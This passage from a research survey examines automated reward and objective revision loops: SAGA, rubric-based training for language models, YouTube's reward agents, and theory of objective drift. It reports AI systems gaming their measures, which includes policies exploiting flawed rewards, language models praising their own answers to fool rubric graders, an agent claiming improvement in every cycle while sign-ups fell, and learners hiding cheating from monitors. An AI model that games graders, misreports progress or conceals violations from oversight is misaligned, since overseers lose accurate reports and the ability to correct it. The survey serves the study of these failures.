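The two lowest correlations seem to have opposite explanations. On Assistax, the raters were more generous than the benchmark. They could see the arm reach the person and hold a plausible pose, but often could not tell whether its tool was touching the right place, so the benchmark had better information. On HumanoidBench, the raters were much stricter, because the benchmark gave credit for upright, forward movement that they did not consider walking or crawling.

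Naturalness is generally harder to judge than completion. On the few clips both people rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. But there was little room for disagreement about the humanoids, which received the lowest possible score in 70 of 73 naturalness ratings. Those ratings cover the nine high-scoring policies from the first section.

On the Assistax benchmark, a robot that was supposed to scratch an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the person's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The same policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

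The exact figures are uncertain because there were two raters, both authors, and the intervals around the lower correlations are wide (0.00 to 0.76 on Assistax). The finding about walking is more reliable, since most people would probably agree that hopping backwards is not walking.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 5 rate completion. On policies with high benchmark scores, its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The human ratings differed by about 0.23 at every level of performance. HumanoidBench shows that a difference from the benchmark is not always a mistake, but people judging the same kinds of clips stayed closer to the benchmark. If the VLM is worst at judging good policies, its ranking becomes less reliable as the search finds better ones, and selection can magnify a judge's errors.

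Some problems came from the camera angle rather than the model's judgement. The angle hid the outcome in some of the clips the VLM scored, and the researchers found out only by watching the clips themselves. They recommend giving VLM judges the measurements that a task depends on, such as speed for a running task.

### Two faults that look alike

The package throw and the walker's backward hop both score well, though the designer wanted neither. They illustrate separate faults that need different repairs.

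The early package rewards gave too little weight to part of the instruction, which was to push with both hands. The success test could not detect this, but it did not favour throwing either, since a robot that pushed the box properly would also pass. RDA could therefore improve the behaviour by rewriting the reward R, without lowering the success rate.

HumanoidBench's own reward for walking can be gamed, as the hand-written hopping and rocking policies in the first section show. If a loop uses that reward as F, rewriting R will not reliably help, because F gives a normal walk no advantage over backward hopping. Someone has to correct the benchmark's reward or choose another measure of success. The scratching robot is a similar case, except that its benchmark already included a measure that scored the behaviour poorly.

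The faults can also combine. Eureka's package policies succeeded 95% of the time, so a loop that selected only on success had almost nothing left to improve, even though the robot was throwing the box.

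## Systems that revise the objectives as well as the reward

In most of the systems described so far, people choose the measure of success, so they also have to correct it if it counts a thrown package as a success. RDA's language model does a little of this work when it rewords a subtask. In some newer systems, a language model adds and reweights objectives throughout a run.

A system that revises objectives changes the selection score F as well as the reward R. In the cube example, the language model might see from recordings that the arm jerks violently and add smooth movement to F, which would bring F closer to what the designer wants. But it might instead change F to accept a one-second hold, which would move F further away. The search does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, because it ranks policies by the current F.

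### How SAGA works

The most developed example is SAGA, a system for scientific design problems such as finding new antibiotics. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that scientists rarely know the right objectives in advance. SAGA automates the cycle in which scientists start with a few measurable objectives, run an optimiser, find something wrong with the results and adjust the objectives.

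The user describes the goal in plain words and can add background information, initial objectives and starting designs. Each round then has four steps:

1. The planner, which uses GPT-5, turns the goal into measurable objectives. Each has a description, a direction (maximise or minimise) and, optionally, a weight.
2. The implementer finds or writes a program to calculate each objective. For new ones, a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 searches the web for methods, then writes and tests the code. If it can't compute an objective reliably, the planner has to revise the plan.
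3. The optimiser searches for designs that score well. This is the inner loop. By default, a language model proposes variations on the best designs so far, but each task can use its own method.
4. The analyser compares the scores with earlier rounds and writes code to examine individual designs. It then reports problems and suggests changes for the planner, or ends the run.

After the last round, a selector (another Claude agent) can pick the final designs from all the rounds.

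Scientists can take part at three levels:

- In co-pilot mode, they can change both the planner's objectives and the analyser's report.
- In semi-pilot mode, they respond only to the analyser's report.
- In autopilot mode, the modules run without human input.

Even in autopilot, people write the goal at the start, and that goal stays fixed for the whole run. The language models have to interpret it again in each round, and no single score has to stay the same throughout.

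SAGA may change how it scores designs, so its own scores can't show whether the designs are improving. Du and colleagues judged the results with separate metrics that SAGA did not see during the run.

### A chemical process with useless equipment

The test closest to ordinary reward design is a chemical engineering task, separating an alcohol–water mixture into two nearly pure streams. This is difficult because at one composition the vapour has the same proportions of alcohol and water as the liquid, so simple distillation cannot separate them further.

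A reinforcement-learning agent designs the process one unit at a time. It can add distillation columns, decanters (which let a liquid settle into layers), mixers and splitters, and can send streams back to earlier units. Du and colleagues tested each trained agent on mixtures containing 2% to 98% of one component, in steps of two percentage points.

When purity was the only objective, the agent fully separated a half-and-half mixture but also added equipment that had no effect on the separation. It did so because the objective didn't penalize useless equipment, not because it was exploiting a loophole to avoid the task. The robot arm likewise receives no penalty for slamming the cube if its reward doesn't include one.

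SAGA proposed further objectives, each with a weight, including the share of each component recovered, the complexity of the process and the efficient use of material. Software combined the objectives into one reward, and the agent trained again from scratch. Each run had three rounds.

The objectives in this task are therefore also the reward terms. Unlike Eureka, SAGA has no fixed success test for ranking its rewards during the run.

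The evaluation scored purity, capital cost and material flow, each from 0 to 1. The flow metric penalises recycled streams larger than the original feed and streams smaller than 1% of it. SAGA's designs scored higher than the purity-only designs on cost and flow. Their purity stayed close to ideal, with slight variation that Du and colleagues attribute to partly conflicting objectives. Individual scores varied more when people were less involved, especially for material flow in the semi-pilot and autopilot modes.

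The comparison favours SAGA somewhat. Each SAGA run trained the agent three times and could keep the best designs from any round, while the purity-only agent had one objective and no later rounds. Purity was both the starting objective and an evaluation metric, so only cost and flow tested whether SAGA could find objectives it had not been given.

### A loophole that a new objective left open

The published logs show how revision works. In one co-pilot run, the first round rewarded purity and overall recovery. Four of the 50 processes had a single product stream that was essentially the original mixture. They had perfect recovery because they lost nothing, but their purities were only 0.46 to 0.74. The analyser correctly identified this as a loophole.

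Co-pilot mode also produced a stricter recovery objective. For each component, the code finds the product stream where that component is most concentrated and calculates how much of it ends up there. The score is the lower of the two results, so a good result for one component can no longer make up for a bad result for the other.

But a process that does nothing still scores 1, because its single product stream counts as the most concentrated stream for both components and contains all of both. Only the purity objective discourages doing nothing.

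A simplicity objective from semi-pilot mode makes doing nothing more attractive. It gives full marks to a process with up to four units. Beyond that, the score for N units is:

simplicity = 1 / (1 + 0.5(N − 4))

A process with eight units scores 0.33, and an empty process scores 1. Both objectives are sensible for comparing processes that work, but neither measures whether a process separates anything.

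### When adding an objective made the designs worse

Another log covers a full run with all three objectives. The table shows the weights and average scores. The recovery figure for round 2 is calculated from the average over all 150 designs.

| Designs | Weights (purity, recovery, simplicity) | Purity | Recovery | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1, 0.3, none | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
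| Round 2 | 1, 0.55, 0.25 | 0.71 | about 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Round 3 | 1, 0.55, 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| Final selection | – | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.51 |

Purity fell sharply when SAGA added simplicity. SAGA then halved the weight on simplicity, and purity partly recovered. This looks like an ordinary trade-off, but the weights suggest otherwise. Under round 2's weights, the average design from round 1 would have scored:

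0.96 + 0.55 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.34 ≈ 1.51

The average design from round 2 scored only about 1.36 on the reward used to train that round's agent, which was lower than the score for round 1, whose agent had not been trained on it. Under round 3's weights, the average design from round 3 scored about 1.30, above round 2's 1.23 but below round 1's 1.46. The new weights did not favour impure designs, so it is more likely that training failed to find the good ones.

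Du and colleagues warn that this agent is sensitive to the choice of objectives and weights and can settle on impractical designs. One such design may be an empty process that does nothing. With a half-and-half mixture, it would earn roughly 1.3 under round 2's weights, if the run used the definitions above. Full separation with eight units would earn about 1.6, but the agent has to learn how to do it. SAGA changed the weights without first training a second agent on the same reward, which would have helped to show whether the weights or the training were at fault.

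The selector limited the damage by taking 36 of its 50 designs from round 1, 5 from round 2 and 9 from round 3. The selected designs achieved about the same purity as those from round 1 and were noticeably simpler. The eight highest-scoring designs all came from round 3, so revision did lead to better processes for some mixtures. For most of the other mixtures, the best design was one that SAGA had produced before it added the simplicity objective.

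### Over-optimised objectives in other fields

SAGA mainly argues that optimisers exploit fixed objectives and that revising the objectives can correct this. The other design tasks support this claim well. To test it, Du and colleagues ran the optimiser alone on the initial objectives.

In the antibiotic task, the optimiser alone pushed predicted antibacterial activity too far, and its molecules scored much lower on drug-likeness, a measure of how closely a molecule resembles existing drugs. In an autopilot run, the analyser found that activity and drug-likeness were negatively correlated (r = −0.37) and that 80% of the highly active molecules contained primary amines, chemical groups that the body may break down quickly. The planner added an objective for metabolic stability, and the new molecules were more drug-like.

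The search for permanent magnets had a similar problem. With fixed objectives, the optimiser found materials with strong magnetisation and low supply risk, but they were not stable enough. In the case of very hard materials, an objective meant to encourage stability led the search towards oxides, which were stable but soft, so the analyser recommended scoring hardness directly.

SAGA's objectives also improved the results of other optimisers, including REINVENT4, a program for designing molecules. This suggests that at least part of SAGA's advantage comes from the objectives themselves, and not just from a longer search.

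### What the laboratory tests found

Computer metrics can be wrong about real molecules, so the researchers also tested some of SAGA's designs in the laboratory.

Du and colleagues made 28 antibiotic candidates and tested them on *E. coli*. Four blocked more than 80% of growth at 128 micrograms per millilitre when combined with a compound that makes the bacteria's outer membrane easier to penetrate. Only one of the four showed little toxicity to two types of human cell at its effective dose. That dose was 128 micrograms per millilitre, while another candidate needed only 16. The researchers present the low-toxicity candidate, which is quite unlike known antibiotics, as a starting point for further work.

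They also tested 24 nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to evade the immune system. Three bound to it. SAGA's combined score separated the three from the other 21 (p = 0.03), but no individual measure did so at the usual 0.05 level.

This result is encouraging because it compares an evolved objective with reality instead of with another computer model. But there were only three binders, and moving one of them a few places down the ranking would raise p above 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 for the combined score and more than 0.05 for the others also does not show that the combined score is reliably better than the best single measure.

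The laboratory results cover only designs from SAGA. They can't show how much revising the objectives contributed to the successes, because they include no designs made under fixed objectives for comparison.

### Human goals and hints about the hidden metrics

The laboratory tests also provide little evidence of what SAGA would do without human direction, because people wrote the initial goal and background for every run, including those in autopilot.

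Human influence can be hard to separate from SAGA's own contribution. The best nanobody has a helix in a region that normally forms a loop, and Du and colleagues see this as a sign that SAGA can explore beyond conventional designs. But in the co-pilot log, a scientist asked for the helix and made it a strict requirement. In semi-pilot mode, SAGA proposed the helix after a scientist asked for improvements to that region. The objectives listed for the first two autopilot rounds do not include it.

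The evaluation metrics were hidden, but some of the prompts contained hints about them. In one task, SAGA designed DNA sequences that switch genes on in one type of liver cell but not in two other cell types. The metrics were selectivity against each of the other cell types, the presence of known liver-related patterns, diversity and stability. The background text listed selectivity and diversity as goals, and known patterns and stability as possible objectives. SAGA beat the other systems by at least 48% on selectivity and by nearly as much on known patterns. This shows that SAGA can turn hints into working objectives, but it is not strong evidence that it can find objectives nobody has mentioned.

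The chemical task was a better test in this respect because its background text mentioned practical design goals in general but not equipment costs or recycled streams. In autopilot mode, SAGA still proposed a penalty on recycling, which is similar to part of the hidden flow metric.

Hidden metrics are proxies too. The one for DNA stability was the share of G and C bases, and a higher share scored better, so a sequence made entirely of G and C would get the top score. One of SAGA's own objectives aimed for a share near 45% and penalised long repeats of one base. On this point, SAGA's objective seems more sensible than the hidden metric.

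Without separate metrics, a user would have to rely on scores and reports that SAGA produced itself. In the three-round chemical run, the selector wrote that every mixture had a "proven separation strategy", but 10 of the 50 selected designs had a purity below 0.9, and the lowest was 0.47. No experiment removed both the human-written goal and the outside evaluation, so the results don't show whether the objectives would stay useful over a long unsupervised run.

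### Rubrics as rewards for language models

Developers face a related problem when they train language models. A program can check a maths answer or run code, but it can't easily check whether medical advice is complete or an essay is well organised.

One solution is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to a particular question. A second language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. The usual score is:

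S = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + …) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here, g is the grade on each criterion, usually 0 or 1, and w is the criterion's weight. A negative weight penalises something undesirable. The highest possible score is 1, and a bad answer can score below 0.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, points out that checking a known answer is a special case of using a rubric, with a single criterion of weight 1. Rubrics extend the same training method to questions with several aspects, including subjective ones. They can also help when the final answer is checkable. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics even if the final answer is right.

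A rubric written in advance can leave out criteria that matter. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, so an answer that also includes an irrelevant fact about solubility still scores 9/9. A new criterion that deducted 3 points for irrelevant detail would lower the score to (9 − 3)/9, or about 0.67.

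### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues designed a method for finding such omissions while a model trains. For each question, the system collects eight answers from the current model and eight from an earlier version. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and writes new weighted criteria for differences that the rubric does not cover. The researchers instruct it to base every criterion on something in the answers and to write criteria that separate helpful answers from those "gaming the system". After merging duplicates, the system adds about eight criteria to the original rubric and uses the longer list for the next training update.

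They also prove a result that explains why this could help. The gap between the actual training update and the ideal one has an upper limit proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria, so adding a missing criterion lowers the limit. But the proof assumes everything already in the rubric belongs there, so the limit does not cover the error added by a criterion the designer would reject.

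The researchers trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with different rubrics and tested it on new questions using only human-written rubrics, so the standard stayed the same. They also used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judge compares answers with those of a reference model. One version of its win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Score on human rubrics | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
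|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Fixed rubrics written by o3-mini | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Fixed rubrics written by people | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human rubrics plus new criteria | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The new criteria improved results on every measure. On the human-written tests, they gave a useful but modest gain of 2.2 points over fixed human rubrics. Models trained on expert questions improved by a similar amount on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 36.2% to 38.1%.

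Human-written rubrics beat fully model-written ones on seven of nine measures, and the version with added criteria started from human-written rubrics. The experiment therefore shows that a model can usefully extend a human-written rubric, but not that it can replace the people who write it.

### Rubrics for research reports

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. A fixed rubric is particularly limiting here because the model may find relevant facts that the rubric's author did not know.

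Before training, GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric for each question from web search results, and these criteria stay in place throughout. During training, GPT-4.1 reads several of the model's reports on the same question and adds two kinds of criteria. Positive criteria reward strengths or new facts that the rubric does not yet cover. Negative criteria penalise bad behaviour, such as copying text word for word from a source to make the citations look accurate.

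To keep the list short, the system drops any added criterion on which all the reports get the same grade. It ranks the rest by how much the grades vary and keeps only the top few. This saves computing time, because a criterion that every report passes doesn't help the training algorithm tell the reports apart. But it could also remove a protection that is working. If no report copies its sources any more, every report passes the rule against copying, so the system drops it. The model might then start copying again until GPT-4.1 detects the problem and writes a new rule. The system also drops criteria that every report fails, including important ones that are still too hard for the model.

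The model's average score on four benchmarks rose from 53.9 before reinforcement learning to 65.6 after it. Much of this gain probably did not depend on changing the rubrics. In a direct comparison, evolving rubrics beat the fixed initial ones by at most 2 points, although the gap widened during training.

The source of the criteria also affected the score. In short training runs with fixed rubrics, the average score rose from 54.7 to 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, to 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with rubrics based on a web search.

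The method does not seem to need a stronger model to write and grade the rubrics. Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the GPT version.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) continues the work on changing rubrics and addresses tasks without checkable answers. It cites EvoLM, another 2026 system, in which the rubrics develop together with the language model.

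### Signs of gaming in rubric training

Models can learn to fool the grader that scores them. Rezaei and colleagues describe an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that models trained on rubrics learned to praise themselves. For example, an answer might begin by saying that the advice below is the most relevant, and the grader might then mark it as relevant. DR Tulu's rule against copying targets a similar trick. These examples don't show how often such gaming happens.

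On AlpacaEval, training on fixed human rubrics raised the ordinary win rate from 30.0% to 46.4%, but the length-corrected rate went from 28.2% to 28.0%. This suggests that nearly all of the apparent improvement came from longer answers. With the new criteria, the ordinary rate rose by 25 points and the corrected rate by about 2. This is not proof of gaming, since longer answers can be better and a rubric naturally rewards covering more points, but the ordinary win rate alone greatly overstates the improvement.

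In DR Tulu, Shao and colleagues compared training that started from the original Qwen3-8B with training that started from a version that had first learned from example reports. The original model reached a higher reward during training but did much worse on the final benchmarks. They suggest that it may have learned to write reports that scored well with the training grader, GPT-4.1-mini, but not with other graders. The gap could also have arisen without gaming, because the benchmarks use different criteria, and when all the reports are poor, a grader may have little besides superficial features to base its scores on. Among training runs that started from the same model, higher rewards usually did go with better benchmark scores.

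### Reward code on YouTube

Language models have also written reward code for YouTube, which has billions of users. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents based on Google's Gemini models that can change the structure of YouTube's video-ranking model, its training algorithm and the reward it learns from.

For a new reward, the process works as follows:

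1. An agent searches user logs for patterns, such as a link between sharing a video and watching for longer.
2. It writes new reward code, and the system trains a ranking model on it.
3. Software checks how well the new model predicts desirable behaviour, such as long watches. It can't compare the usual training error, because a different reward makes the learning task easier or harder.
4. A second agent ranks the candidates, tries the best ones on live users and records the results.

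People supply the initial research idea and review the results of the live tests. The second agent's prompt also limits how far certain metrics may move.

In one case, the agent added a signal for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The old reward had the form (A + B) × C, and the new one multiplied all of this by the new signal. In another case, the agent changed four numbers in an existing reward. It took two weeks, after people had tried for several months without finding settings that improved both of the main metrics. The live results, with 95% intervals, were:

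| Change to the reward | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New engagement signal | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Four retuned numbers | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

The surface-level metric covers only the recommendations on the YouTube page where people watch a video. The percentage gains are tiny but normal for a mature product. The agents' improvements, including changes to other parts of the system, beat 64% of recent human-made launches on the YouTube-level metric and 73% on the surface-level one.

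Some of the measured gain may still be luck, as with LIMEN's robot policies. The agents run around 100 experiments a week, compared with roughly one to ten for human engineers, and ordinary 95% intervals do not correct for picking the best of many noisy results.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent can redefine "the business logic of success". This is true of the training reward but not of the live metrics, which people chose and listed in the prompt in order of importance. In this respect, the system is closer to Eureka than to SAGA.

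It is harder to tell what that final measure rewards, because the published results identify the metrics only as "YouTube-level" and "surface-level". The stated aim is long-term user satisfaction, but the new reward signal and the check on long watches both measure engagement. If the live metrics mainly measure engagement too, all three could improve while people become less satisfied with the time they spend on the site.

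## Why self-revised objectives can drift from the designer's intent

A loop that edits its own objectives can end up selecting for something the designer never wanted, even if every edit looked sensible at the time. Objective drift is the widening gap, over rounds of revision, between what the loop selects for and what the designer intended. Theorems support some of the possible causes and experiments support others, but the claim that drift builds up over long runs is still mostly conjecture.

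### When a proxy can mislead

A proxy can reward a change for the worse if it ranks any two policies the wrong way round. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. A true reward and a proxy are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which:

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′)

Here J is the return that a policy earns on average.

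Their main example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values each clean room at 1, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean, this proxy is safe because it never reverses the owner's preferences, although it sometimes scores two choices equally when the owner prefers one. A proxy that counts only the attic is not safe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

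Even the two-room proxy fails once the robot can randomize some of its choices. Cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen is worth 2 to the owner and scores 1 on the proxy. Cleaning the attic every time and the bedroom one time in ten is worth only 1.1 to the owner but scores 1.1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can assign any probabilities to actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives all policies the same return. The result also holds if we consider only near-optimal policies.

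For any finite list of policies and any true reward, however, there is an unhackable proxy that does more than copy the true ranking. A reward search compares a finite list in each round, so its selection score F could be unhackable for one batch of 16 policies. But the theorem does not identify which scores are unhackable, and the next round has 16 new policies that F may rank wrongly.

Optimising a hackable proxy could lower the true reward, but it won't necessarily do so. Skalse and colleagues cite tests by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They also accept that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes the same criticism and argues for a threshold on the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a version in which a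 proxy is hackable if its best policy earns less true reward than some reference policy. This is closer to what most designers care about, since an imperfect policy that beats the current one is still useful.

### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources. A robot optimises a proxy that represents some of these attributes correctly but omits the others.

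One of their examples is a website that recommends content. The designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, which represents limits such as users' attention. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. Here is one path that fits these rules:

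| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout, while overall utility rises to 20 and then falls below its starting level. A designer who checked only the first half would conclude that the proxy worked.

The loss is limited in this example because pushing diversity and well-being below 0 would not free any more resources. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any incomplete proxy for long enough will push utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the possible states with at least a given utility must form a closed and bounded set.) Second, an omitted attribute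 must have enough room to fall.

Under these conditions, leaving out a single attribute is enough for the damage to outweigh the gains if optimization continues. A loop that adds objectives one at a time therefore has no guarantee of avoiding this unless its list is complete. It may still do better in practice, because it may stop before that point.

### Selecting the winner also selects its errors

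Suppose that the loop scores 16 candidates, and that each score is the candidate's true value plus an error. Let the true value and the error be independent and normally distributed, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winner's average score is:

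1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.5

True value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to the winner's score. The winner's true value therefore averages 1.25, compared with 1.77 if the scores had no errors.

A larger search still helps in this case. The best of 400 candidates scores about 4.2 on average and has a true value of about 2.1. But the score now exceeds the true value by 2.1, up from 1.25.

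The effect on later rounds depends on the source of the error. If the winning reward scored well because of a lucky training run, training with it again will reveal this, as it did for LIMEN's robot arm. If F itself is at fault, for example because it gives a humanoid full credit for hopping backwards, training again will reproduce the mistake. The next round then starts from a reward that already scores well because of the flaw, and may produce one that exploits it further.

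People also overfit rewards to the conditions in which they test them. In a 2023 study of trial-and-error reward design, Booth, Knox and colleagues used computational experiments to show that a reward can overfit a particular learning algorithm and its settings. They also found evidence that experts overfit rewards in a controlled study. Automation makes it easier to run many more trials, which creates more chances to overfit.

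### Rare but very large errors

In a normal distribution, extreme errors are very unlikely. Suppose instead that 99 candidates in 100 have no error, and the other has a loophole that adds 20 points to its score. A search of 16 candidates includes at least one loophole about 15% of the time, and the winner's true value averages about 1.5. A search of 400 includes at least one about 98% of the time, and the winner's average true value falls to about 1.0. The larger search does worse because any candidate with a loophole beats every candidate without one.

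*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result about training language models on human feedback. Developers often penalize the model for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. If the reward's errors have light tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare enough, loosening this penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the errors have heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward but are no more useful than the original model.

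Kwa and colleagues also measured existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails. This is reassuring for that kind of training, but they did not measure reward code written by a language model. The form of F probably matters, because a success rate cannot exceed 1, so its errors are bounded, while a sum of rewards may have no maximum, especially if a policy can collect the same bonus repeatedly.

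### When the yardstick changes

The mechanisms described so far can operate even if F never changes. Once the loop revises F, the score can rise without the behaviour improving. Suppose the cube arm manages a two-second hold in 60% of attempts and a one-second hold in 90%. Relaxing the test from two seconds to one, as in the previous section, raises the score from 0.6 to 0.9, although the arm behaves exactly as before.

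Changing the weights can also raise the total score without improving the arm's behavior. If the arm scores 0.9 for reaching the cube and 0.2 for holding it, equal weights give a total of 0.55, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.83. A proposer that tries to show progress could therefore reduce the weight on difficult terms or drop them.

It is unclear how often systems drift from the designer's intent by reducing the weight on difficult objectives. Reducing the weight can be sensible, and it may have been when SAGA halved the weight on simplicity. DR Tulu's rule for dropping criteria that every report fails carries a similar risk of drift.

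A partial remedy is to score old designs under the new objective and new designs under the old one. If a new design scores higher under both, it is an improvement by either standard. If each design scores higher under the objective it was built for, the scores alone cannot show which objective is closer to the designer's intent.

Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, classifies systems like SAGA as two-level optimisation problems, where the outer level changes the goals and the inner level searches for designs. Tuning the settings of a learning algorithm has the same structure, but its outer level has its own target, performance on validation data that the inner level does not train on. A loop that revises its goals has no equivalent target unless someone provides one.

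### Loops that grade their own progress

A language model that judges whether a revision helped may mistake activity for progress. Park and Choi (2026) tested this in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* with an agent that edited a website to increase sign-ups. The agent could change the landing page, the text and the steps in the sign-up process. A simulator calculated how many users would sign up, based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The researchers isolated the simulator from the agent.

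They compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

- The loop accepts whatever the agent reports as an improvement.
- A stronger model reads the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. Its prompt demands evidence and tells it to reject by default.
- The loop accepts a change only if sign-ups actually rise.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but sign-ups stayed flat or fell in 56% of them. When the loop relied on these claims, it reached a good version of the site and then made it 19% worse by accepting harmful changes. Of the changes the stronger judge accepted, 44% reduced sign-ups, and it also rejected 38% of the real improvements.

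The same judge made no false acceptances on another task, where it could verify success from the files, so its problem on the website task was probably a lack of evidence rather than a lack of skill. The agent did almost as well with less feedback, averaging 110 sign-ups when it learned only whether the loop had accepted each change and 113 when it saw the simulator's numbers. This was a small pilot with one main task and simulated users, so the exact error rates may not apply elsewhere.

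### Gaming without training

The proposer can learn to exploit F without any change to its weights, as long as its prompt includes earlier attempts and their scores. In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues named this problem in-context reward hacking. In their example, an agent trying to increase engagement on Twitter rereads its old tweets and makes them more controversial, which increases both engagement and toxicity.

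Park and Choi describe another 2024 experiment, by a different Pan and colleagues, in which a language model repeatedly revised essays. The score from a language model evaluator rose, while the essays' actual quality stagnated or declined.

Most reward loops, including Eureka, show the proposer how its earlier rewards scored on the fitness function F. The loop can therefore exploit errors in F even when the proposer's weights are frozen. Selection would have this effect even if the proposer ignored the scores, because the loop keeps whichever rewards F ranks highest.

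### Penalties that miss some violations

When a judge notices bad behaviour, the obvious revision is to add a penalty for it. But the penalty applies only when the judge detects a violation. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyses a learner that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Under this penalty, concealed cheating pays more than open cheating if:

d_open − d_concealed > c

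The two d's are the probabilities of detection, and c is the extra loss from concealment as a share of the reward. If the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, the difference is 0.6. Concealed cheating then yields more reward on average than open cheating, unless the extra loss is at least 0.6 of the reward. This comparison doesn't show whether honest work would yield even more.

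In this model, concealment means any cheating that the monitor detects less often, whether or not it is deliberate. For example, if a camera covers the front of the table, a penalty for slamming the cube might move the slamming to the back.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, make a broader argument without a similar formula. Training penalises only detected violations, so it cannot favour a policy that always follows a rule over one that follows it only where a violation would be noticed. If some tasks can be completed only by breaking the rule unnoticed, training favours the policy that does so.

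Increasing the penalty may not help either, depending on the training algorithm. GRPO, which is widely used for language models, compares several attempts at the same task and rescales their rewards by the spread within the group. Suppose seven attempts earn 1 each and the eighth breaks a rule and earns −P. After rescaling, the eighth gets about −2.65 whether P is 1 or 100. *TAP* (2026), which trains agents to carry out real-world tasks safely, tested this by multiplying negative rewards by 4 or 8. Even where violations fell, the agents did not check more often before acting. A proposer that responds to violations by raising a penalty's weight may therefore change very little.

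An incomplete view of what happens can distort ordinary feedback as well as penalties. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse and colleagues, mentions a robot that fooled the reward model by moving between the camera and the object it should have grasped. *When Your AI Deceives You*, by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), proves that under certain conditions, learning from people who see only part of what happens must produce a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, puts extra effort into making a good impression, or does both. More feedback of the same kind would not necessarily correct this, because the people giving it would still lack the same information.

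### How drift differs from reward tampering

Reward tampering means that an agent corrupts the process that produces its reward, for example by interfering with a sensor or the memory that stores the reward. The boundary with ordinary reward hacking is not sharp, because a reward function could penalise tampering if it received the relevant information as input. Drift can happen without tampering, since the robot arm has no access to the reward code and the proposer is allowed to edit it.

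In 2016, Everitt and colleagues studied whether a rational agent would change its own utility function if it could, and found that it depends on which utility function the agent uses to judge the future. If a robot arm that lifts cubes could switch to a utility function that gives full marks for doing nothing, the switch would score perfectly under the new function but very badly under the current one, because the arm would never lift another cube. An agent that uses its current function to predict and judge the consequences therefore has no reason to switch.

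A loop that ranks each round's designs by that round's objective is more like an agent that uses the new function. Evaluating proposed revisions with the old F instead would prevent drift, but it would also prevent many corrections. If F counts a thrown package as a success, F provides no basis for choosing a version that does not, so the justification for a good revision has to come from evidence outside both versions.

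### How revision can correct an objective

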